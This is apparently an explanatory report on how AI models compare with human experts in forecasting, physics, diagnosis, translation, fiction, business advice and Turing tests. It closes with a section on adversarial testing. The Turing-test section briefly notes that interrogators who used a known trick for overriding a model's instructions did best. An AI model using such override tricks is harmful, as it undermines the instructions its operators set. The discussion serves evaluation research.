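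Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring contest, in which professionals answered 99 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. They had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the professionals' answers, but their news may have been fresher if the professionals forecast early and didn't update. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so luck on the contest questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

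The result still depended heavily on which bots were on the team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot. The contest therefore supports the claim that ten strong bots together forecast about as well as ten of Metaculus's best people on questions that resolve within a few months, but not that a single bot is as good as the best human forecaster. These professionals are, however, a far higher standard than the median adult.

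A second comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that, on the institute's own benchmark, models likely match superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

Both contests used ordinary questions about what will happen. A conditional question asks how one event would affect another, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The institute found about a year ago that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November 2026, experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them, though a new experiment to measure this was under way.

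### Theoretical physics

In early 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found that the leading models couldn't solve most of its research-level problems. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that looked harder, from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravitation. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

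Some problems came from the specialists' private notes. More often, the specialists changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. A solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

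GPT-6 Astra could search the web and run code, and had eight hours for most problems. Without the web it solved 46 of the 50, so it must have learned much of the relevant literature in training. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without the web. Each model had only one attempt per problem, and with so few problems the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 98% is about 89% to almost 100%. Some specialists used AI tools while preparing their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way.

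Most of these problems seem to qualify as bounded text tasks. Astra's runs averaged about 77,000 tokens of new text per problem, including its output, which is less than a tenth of its context window.

No group of people took the test. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. One of them took about a day to adapt his own earlier calculation for the black hole problem. These times don't show how often people get the problems right, and the best evidence on that came from the marking.

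### Errors in the answer key

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made mistakes on several more problems. When the researchers consulted the specialists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists fixed these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all correct.

A faulty answer key puts a ceiling on every honest score. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong official answer, and p the share that the model really gets right. If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its reported score is

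reported score = p × (1 − e)

Suppose the official answers to four of the 50 problems had been wrong, so that e is 8%. A perfect solver would score only 92%, and a model that answered 98% of the problems correctly would score about 90%. The specialists would score 100% because the key consists of their own solutions, even though only 92% of those were correct. The model would look ten points worse than the specialists despite being six points better. A model could score above 92% only by repeating some of the key's errors, which would suggest contamination.

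Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model is right half the time, most of its disagreements with the key are its own mistakes, and a few errors in the key hardly affect its rank. But most disagreements may be errors in the key once the model is right 98% of the time, and testers who don't investigate them will conclude that the model has stalled just below human level.

Correcting the key can also bias the score. If testers recheck only the questions that the model got "wrong", its score can rise but can't fall, because they won't find wrong answers that the model shares with the key. Testers should also recheck a random sample of the answers that agreed, and whoever does the rechecking shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

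The hidden errors don't affect the comparison between Astra and the specialists, though, because each would count once against both. Where the two disagreed, the specialists' original answer was wrong on several problems and Astra's was wrong on one. That problem, which no model solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

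The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code, does well-defined calculations of this kind at least as accurately as the specialists who set them, though the specialists may have checked these solutions less carefully than work they meant to publish. The test marks only final answers, and the model doesn't have to find a question worth asking or turn it into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are weak at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related problem when the first proves too hard.

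### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft tested diagnosis on old cases, though they were probably new to most of the participating physicians. Its system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The latest results appeared in the journal *Science*, and Microsoft announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores.

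| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure for the hard cases. The physician or the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests in text. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what each request would uncover. If a test isn't in the file, this model invents a plausible result. Another model marks the final diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 112 of its decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they judged too strict.

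#### Whether the cases were new

The journal published the 304 hard cases between 2017 and 2025, so a model could have trained on them. To check, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest, most of which appeared after the tested models had finished training. The system did about as well on these as on the older cases, which is good evidence against memorisation for the models of early 2025.

The check doesn't cover the newer models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* attributes the best results in the *Science* study to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both models could have been trained on more of the cases. Still, the earlier system reached 85.5% using OpenAI's o3, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of a 47-point lead. The emergency cases came from an existing database, MIMIC-IV-ED, so they weren't written for the contest either.

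#### Who the physicians were

The physicians in the 2025 study were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They scored 19.9%. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged haste. They couldn't use search engines or other online sources, because the published cases were easy to find.

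Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that physicians normally have textbooks and colleagues to consult, and that 21 people were too few for broad conclusions. The first objection is more serious, because even the best of the 21 scored 41%, and a larger sample of similar physicians would be unlikely to close the gap. In the *Science* study, physicians could use reference materials and scored 36.1% on the hard cases. Access to references probably explains part of the rise, though other conditions may have changed too.

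They still worked alone, whereas in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist or discuss them with a team. UA.News notes that the study tested neither option. Nori and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases. The results therefore support the claim that MAI-DxO is more accurate than an individual generalist with reference materials, but they can't show whether it would beat a kidney specialist on a kidney case.

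The underlying model accounts for most of the performance. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases without the panel, and the panel did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases.

Every patient in the hard set was ill, so we can't use those cases to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone healthy. The emergency cases are more typical, but they also include only patients the hospital later admitted. Measuring false alarms would require adding people a doctor had examined and sent home.

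## Blind judging of writing, translation and professional advice

A translation, a short story or a page of business advice has no single right answer, so researchers ask people which version is better. In the usual blind test, judges read a human text and a model's text, unlabeled and in random order, and either pick one or score both.

### Win rates and agreement

Suppose three judges each read the same five pairs of stories. In each pair, a person wrote one story and a model wrote the other.

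| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Share of judge pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Model | Person | 1/3 |
| 2 | Model | Person | Model | 1/3 |
| 3 | Model | Model | Model | 1 |
| 4 | Person | Model | Model | 1/3 |
| 5 | Person | Person | Person | 1 |

The model wins 9 of the 15 verdicts, a win rate of 60%. If the researchers first take the majority verdict on each pair, the model wins four of the five pairs, or 80%. The 60% is how often a single reader prefers the model's story, and the 80% is how often the majority of a three-reader panel does.

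To measure agreement, average the last column, which gives 0.60. Some of that agreement is luck. Judges who chose at random but favoured the model 60% of the time would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of verdicts. A common measure called Fleiss' kappa removes this share:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value can come from careless judges, real differences in taste, or two texts of nearly equal quality.

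The 15 verdicts cover only ten stories. Adding judges would show more precisely what people think of those stories, but a claim about writing in general would require more stories and more writers.

### Choices that change the result

It matters which people a model is compared with, since a model that beats hobbyists may lose to published novelists. The choice of judges can even reverse a result. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, tend to rank human translations lower when these diverge from a reference translation, and to favour literal machine translations. Good translators often avoid the literal wording, so such judges may penalise skilled work.

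Judges may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, and a short excerpt can't show whether the writer could sustain a plot. Selecting among a model's outputs is a form of editing that is easy to overlook. If a researcher generates ten stories and enters the best, the human writer should get similar help from an editor.

Judges can also see texts one at a time or side by side. A judge who sees only one translation may miss an omission that would be obvious next to a fuller version. In 2026 the annual translation contest WMT adopted a method for evaluating multiple translations at once, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026).

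### Machine translation since 2018

In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system had reached parity with people in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of the human and machine translations.

A small test can meet that definition of parity even when the machine is worse. If judges prefer the machine's version in 45 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, so the result is only one standard error from an even split and counts as parity. The same 45% in 1,000 comparisons would be more than three standard errors from an even split and would not count as parity.

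Two groups soon re-examined Microsoft's claim of human parity. One of them, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters compare human and machine translations for adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and fluency, using either isolated sentences or whole documents. The raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. Raters who see only isolated sentences can't notice, for example, that a translation spells a minister's name differently from one sentence to the next.

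Toral and colleagues examined how the choice of judges and source texts affected comparisons of human and machine translation. Professional translators distinguished the two more clearly than non-experts did. Part of the test consisted of English articles translated into Chinese, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On articles first written in Chinese, human translators still outperformed the machine.

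#### How human translations rank at WMT

WMT has since moved to professional judges and whole documents. Its organisers often enter a human translation among the machine ones, and annotators mark the errors in each. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results for three years. The table gives two ranks where the contest included two human translations.

| Year | Languages | Rank of human translation | Segments with an error |
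|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
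| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

One or two human translations can't represent the whole profession. The 2023 Chinese-to-English translation was probably just a poor one, since the other human translations that year ranked first. The 2024 Spanish translation is harder to dismiss, because seven systems ranked above it even though only 19% of its segments had errors, the lowest share in the table.

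*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent WMT comparison with human translators. The organisers used texts first written in the source language and chose difficult ones where they had enough material. Human translations took or shared first place for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other models in 14 pairs.

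The same system wouldn't beat the human translation 14 times by luck, though one of the dozens of systems in the contest might do so once. The conditions also didn't consistently favour machines. For speech in Czech, the human translators worked from transcripts corrected against the video, while the systems received the uncorrected transcripts and the original recordings.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that the best systems of 2025 translated general texts at least as well as the translators WMT hired, in most of the language pairs tested. The evidence is much weaker for literature, because the English literary test was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction site. Separate tests found that leading systems still had trouble with specialist terminology, non-standard writing and grammatical gender in some languages, so the claim holds on average but not for every kind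 of text.

The 2026 contest can't update this comparison because judges could rank the systems against one another, but not against someone who had translated the text from scratch. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *In the Blind* that ten language pairs had no human reference translation, so the team built substitutes from the output of seven models. For the other pairs, according to WMT (2026), any references would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected.

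### Fiction in the style of known authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the strongest blind comparison with expert fiction writers, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of them studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The recruits wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Each writer received descriptions of the content and style, along with 20 sample excerpts. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

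GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, choosing either the better-written one or the one closer in style to a passage by the real author. No writer judged their own work.

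The paper reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one. For a single pair, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the AI's win rate. An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds overwhelming but corresponds to a win rate of 74%. The table converts all the results to win rates for the AI.

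| AI text | Question | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures appear to come from the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results. They are probably higher than the table implies because they count the majority verdict of three readers on each pair, which exaggerates a preference, as in the example with five pairs. The first figure is consistent with this, since 124 of the 150 prompted pairs is 82.7%.

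#### Where readers and experts disagree

General readers and experts reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted text. Their written reasons help explain why. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Their kappa for the quality of prompted text was 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers. Combined with the win rates, these values imply that two experts gave the same verdict about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. The general readers' preference for AI was therefore slight and detectable only across thousands of verdicts, and one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's.

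Experts who trained in similar programmes may share a taste, so their high agreement doesn't make them right. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies. Average readers preferred AI texts even to those of canonical authors like Shakespeare, while critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. A publisher interested in sales and a prize jury could reasonably rely on different groups, so anyone who claims that a model "writes as well as people" has to say which readers judged the writing.

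#### What the fine-tuning result supports

The fine-tuned models had an advantage in preparation because they trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers were given 20 excerpts, although the writers may have already known the books. The expert judges came from the same group as the human writers, so any bias would probably favor the human writing. They still preferred the AI's writing 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to win rates of about 52% to 63%.

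The task was to write page-length imitations. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain in a longer work. That is reasonable for style, but a page can't show whether the plot would hold together over 300 more. They acknowledged that the models of the time couldn't sustain a plot at that length without human steering. The prompted models date from 2024, so the experts' low opinion of them is also a poor guide to how experts would judge Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

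### Executive decisions

Professional advice can also be judged blind, but judges have to assess both how it reads and whether it would work. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. In one, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between opening 300 stores in Italy, entering a joint venture there, and investing mainly at home. Forty-seven business specialists wrote the questions from their own experience and graded six models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

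Two specialists marked each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as reasoning, checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked it against the other answers to the same question. An answer counted as solving the question if its average mark was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the requirements.

For 33 questions, the specialist who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer. Other specialists graded it blind, mixed in with the models' answers. The table gives the results for those 33 questions.

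| Writer | Solved | Ranked first | Average mark | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 92.4% | 74.2% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 9.1% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 6.1% | 3.80 | 51.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the specialists' result with Claude Fable 5's 56.9%, but that score covers all 413 questions. On the 33 questions the specialists answered, the gap is 53 points, which is far too large for the small sample to explain.

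The test's design explains at least part of the gap between the models' answers and the ideal ones. The people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for, while the models didn't. The authors had also rewritten each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This favours requirements that a reader wouldn't guess from the question. The grocery question, for example, asks for a one-page memo, but its checklist requires a year-by-year breakdown of investment and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy.

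The specialists led Claude Fable 5 by only 0.29 points on a five-point scale in the marks for general quality, which depend less on the checklist. The rankings are better evidence of a real gap. The specialists came first 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected if all seven answers to each question were equally good. But the graders also had the checklist when they ranked the answers, so the rankings may partly reflect it.

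Graders often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement on rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, two specialists agreed on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time. One answer to the grocery question got 5 out of 5 for practicality from one grader and 2 from the other.

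EuroExec therefore shows that models often omit what a question's author considers essential. To show that models give worse advice than a typical specialist, the researchers would need answers from specialists who hadn't seen the checklist. These specialists would probably score below 92.4%, since even the graders differed so much, but they might still beat the models by a wide margin.

### Literary and linguistic analysis

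*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 models but no people, so it did not measure human performance. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars contributed its 236 questions and ideal answers, and six of them graded the models on a scale from 0 to 2.

One question quotes Othello calling Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech shows his jealousy. A good answer has to reject the premise, because he doesn't yet suspect her and "wretch" is a term of affection here. Another question gives Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asks for an analysis. All 17 models scored zero on this question. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

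Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. The average for literary analysis was only 35.1%, but this includes small models and two never trained to follow instructions, so it doesn't show how well the leading models do.

The grading wasn't blind either, because assessors could see the models' names. Each answer received only one human score, so Foster and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between assessors. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a second judge on reworded questions, ranked the models in almost the same order as the assessors did. That supports the ranking, but both judges relied on the same ideal answers, about 50 of which were just one example of a correct answer.

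A score of 72.3% might be higher or lower than another scholar would get. Literary critics disagree about interpretation, and one who had never seen the ideal answers would surely lose marks too. LALA identifies kinds of question that models often get wrong, such as those with a false premise, but that people do better on them is still an assumption. Giving the questions to a few dozen scholars who hadn't contributed, and hiding from the graders who wrote each answer, would show how people compare with models.

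### Telling human and AI writing apart

Blind judging works only if judges can't guess the author, and by late 2026 models could do so from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time, with no web access or samples for comparison. Across 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people.

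This is evidence of a difference, which may or may not be a defect. In the same experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Having a recognizable style does not mean that those reviewers wrote badly.

Some features that identify AI text don't affect its quality. According to the models' explanations, Claude puts spaces around its dashes in news articles, and GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Other features are weaknesses, such as Gemini's clichés and the invented sources and quotations in its news articles.

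The fiction experiment better separates whether text is recognisable as AI-written from whether it is good. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting, yet general readers preferred them to the human-written ones on quality. Expert readers tended to reject the excerpts that the detector scored as most likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. So some of what made the text recognisable was also a flaw in the experts' eyes. The detector flagged only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models.

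A model whose writing is recognisable fails at tasks that require it to pass for someone else, such as ghostwriting or a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In a translation or a memo, the recognisable features matter only if they make the text worse.

### Sameness across many texts

Someone who has read nine of a model's stories may be disappointed by the tenth, even if it is as good as the first, because it resembles the others. Desai and colleagues describe several earlier studies that found strong similarities between the writing of different models, including in the kinds of story they tell. According to model-generated descriptions in their own tests, Claude's stories often end quietly and refer back to the opening, and Gemini's stories use common default names for characters.

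A pairwise test can't detect that a model's stories are too similar to each other. If each judge reads one story by a model and one by a person, the model's story may win every time because of its quiet ending. But a magazine that replaced its human writers with the model would be worse off, because 20 quiet endings would make it dull.

Whether sameness counts as a shortfall depends on how people will use the texts. An editor compiling an anthology needs variety, and so does a company asking for 50 product ideas. A law firm would want 50 lease summaries to follow one pattern.

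The human comparison must also match the model's intended use. Ten stories by one novelist resemble one another too, so a model replacing a single writer needs only as much variety as that writer. If it would replace ten contributors to a magazine, the tester should compare ten of its stories with one from each of ten people, using the same ten prompts for both sets. Judges would read both sets in full and say which they would rather publish. To measure how much variety affects their preference, the tester could ask other judges to compare the same stories one pair at a time. If the model's stories win in pairs but lose as a set, they are good individually but too similar to one another.

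## Adversarial tests and the search for failures

A model can score well on average despite many wrong answers, but one kind of task that people can do and the model can't is enough to refute a claim that it matches people on every task. Anyone who doubts such a claim therefore has good reason to search for failures instead of sampling questions at random. The search can easily mislead, because every model will get something wrong if a tester asks enough questions.

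### What counts as a counterexample

A task is a counterexample to the claim that a model has human-level ability on every task in a domain if it belongs to that domain, the reference population has been shown to be able to do it, and the model repeatedly fails it under fair conditions.

"Demonstrably" means that somebody has tested people. A tester may feel sure that any solicitor would notice a missing clause, but that is an assumption until some solicitors have answered the question.

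The word "repeatedly" excludes occasional slips. Suppose people succeed at a task 95% of the time and the claim allows a margin of 3 points, so the model needs 92%. A model that succeeds 98% of the time meets the claim but still fails one attempt in 50, so a tester who keeps trying will eventually see a failure. Three failures in ten new attempts are much stronger evidence against the claim, since a model with a success rate of exactly 92% would fail three or more times in ten only 4% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

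Those attempts should use different wordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On one benchmark, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6% of repeats but in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. A model may therefore fail ten times in a row because of how the question is worded. If rephrasing the question removes the failure, the tester has found a sensitivity to wording, which matters to users but doesn't show that the task is beyond the model.

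### The three-party Turing test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known adversarial test of machines in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), two cognitive scientists ran the three-party test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had released the first results a year earlier in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the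 software delayed the machine's replies so their speed wouldn't give it away.

The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

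| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the basic prompt, but that result would have been a poor counterexample, because adding a paragraph of instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old doubled the score. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The human witnesses got no such help, and the researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do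 so.

LLaMa's pass is less secure than GPT-4.5's. Students chose it as the human in 45% of 108 games, which counts as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, so students might be able to identify the person in as many as 64% of games against it.

#### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa with the same prompt in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

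GPT-5's lower score can't be attributed to the longer games, because the model changed as well. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a cleaner comparison, and each scored about ten points lower than it had with Prolific participants in the five-minute games. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the extra time helped interrogators a little, though not enough to do better than random guessing against LLaMa.

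### Why casual judges miss failures

These results support the narrow claim that, with a suitable prompt, the models could pass for a person in a short text chat with an untrained stranger. The results are weak evidence that the models could do everything else a person can do in text, partly because of what the interrogators asked.

In 61% of the five-minute games, the interrogator made small talk, for instance about the witness's day or job. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on so much text about both. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or used a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few tried either. It is unclear whether these methods themselves helped or whether better interrogators happened to choose them.

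There was also little time to search. The median conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator put about four questions to each witness. Imagine that a model fails on 5% of the kinds of question that an interrogator might ask, and that the interrogator chooses among them at random. The chance of meeting at least one failure in n questions is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 19% for four questions. The 15-minute games had about 11 questions per witness, which raises the chance to 43%. Two hours at the same pace would allow about 88 questions and a 99% chance.

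Even then, the interrogator has to interpret the failure correctly, and in a Turing test a mistake can count in the machine's favour. Interrogators may take a wrong sum as a sign of a human and a perfect answer to a hard question as a sign of a machine. A witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons most often given with a correct verdict. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

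Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, which is further evidence that they misread what they saw. If its conversations had been indistinguishable from a person's, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. Someone who reversed every verdict would have found the real person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen infer that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which may differ from how people actually behave.

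Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent chatbot use made interrogators more accurate. But nobody recruited specialists, paid for correct verdicts or let interrogators practise with feedback. Any of these might produce interrogators who are much better at finding failures.

### Longer tests with tougher judges

Two older proposals are meant to fix the judges' weakness. One is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doesn't. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. The other is a forecasting question on Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The table compares both with the 2026 study. The rules of the bet come from *A wager on the Turing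 test* (Kurzweil, 2002).

| | Jones and Bergen | Metaculus | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes | At least 2 hours | 2 hours for each interview |
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Experts on AI and how it fails | Three people whom a committee selects |
| Human witnesses | Other participants | Experts on AI and how it fails | Three people whom the judges don't know |
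| Condition for passing | Judges choose the machine about half the time or more | At least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the people | At least two of three judges call it human, and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people |

A two-hour chat is still a bounded text task. Two people who each typed 40 words a minute without pausing would produce 9,600 words, or at most about 16,000 tokens. Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) stresses that only text passes between the parties. Another Metaculus question, whose criteria are copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can also send images and audio.

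In these questions, an "adversarial" test is one in which judges must ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants and try to unmask the computer, according to the wording quoted in the forum post *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* In the long, informed version, the human witnesses must also do their best to prove that they are human. An expert witness might therefore volunteer the kind of answer that models get wrong, whereas the students in the 2026 study mostly chatted.

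The Metaculus judges are demanding, but the pass mark is lenient. Suppose five people and one machine take part. Judges guessing at random would pick the machine as the least human one time in six, but the rule lets the machine pass even if half of the judges pick it, which is three times the rate expected by chance. A machine could therefore pass while being noticeably less convincing than most people.

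The bet has stricter pass conditions but very few judges, so luck matters. If a computer has a 35% chance of fooling each judge, and the judges decide independently, the chance that it fools at least two of three is

3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 0.28

or 28%. It also has to pass the ranking test, which makes success less likely. But a session includes at least three trials, and the published rules don't explain how to combine them. The supporters of a machine can also call for several sessions before the last one in 2029, although they have to pay for them.

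The rules allow the committee to choose expert judges but don't require it. They define a human as someone without machine-enhanced intelligence, and they count using an external computer as enhancement. Read literally, this bars judges from using software to find difficult questions, which a serious tester would now do.

Neither the five-minute nor the 15-minute game comes close to meeting these conditions. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim. He found the chatbot lacking and posted his own conversation with it.

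A two-hour test with expert judges would find more failures, but it would still mix failures at tasks with failures to pass as human. If a judge identifies a model because it translated a poem in three seconds, the model has lost without failing at anything a person can do. A tester who wants counterexamples can avoid this by telling searchers which system is the model and asking them for tasks that it fails and people don't.

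### Collecting questions that models get wrong

Researchers began collecting such questions on a large scale several years before current models appeared. Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled a model. For a passage about a museum that opened in 1989 and closed a year later, a writer might offer "The museum celebrated its tenth anniversary", which the passage contradicts without mentioning an anniversary. When the model got a statement wrong, other people checked that the writer's label was right.

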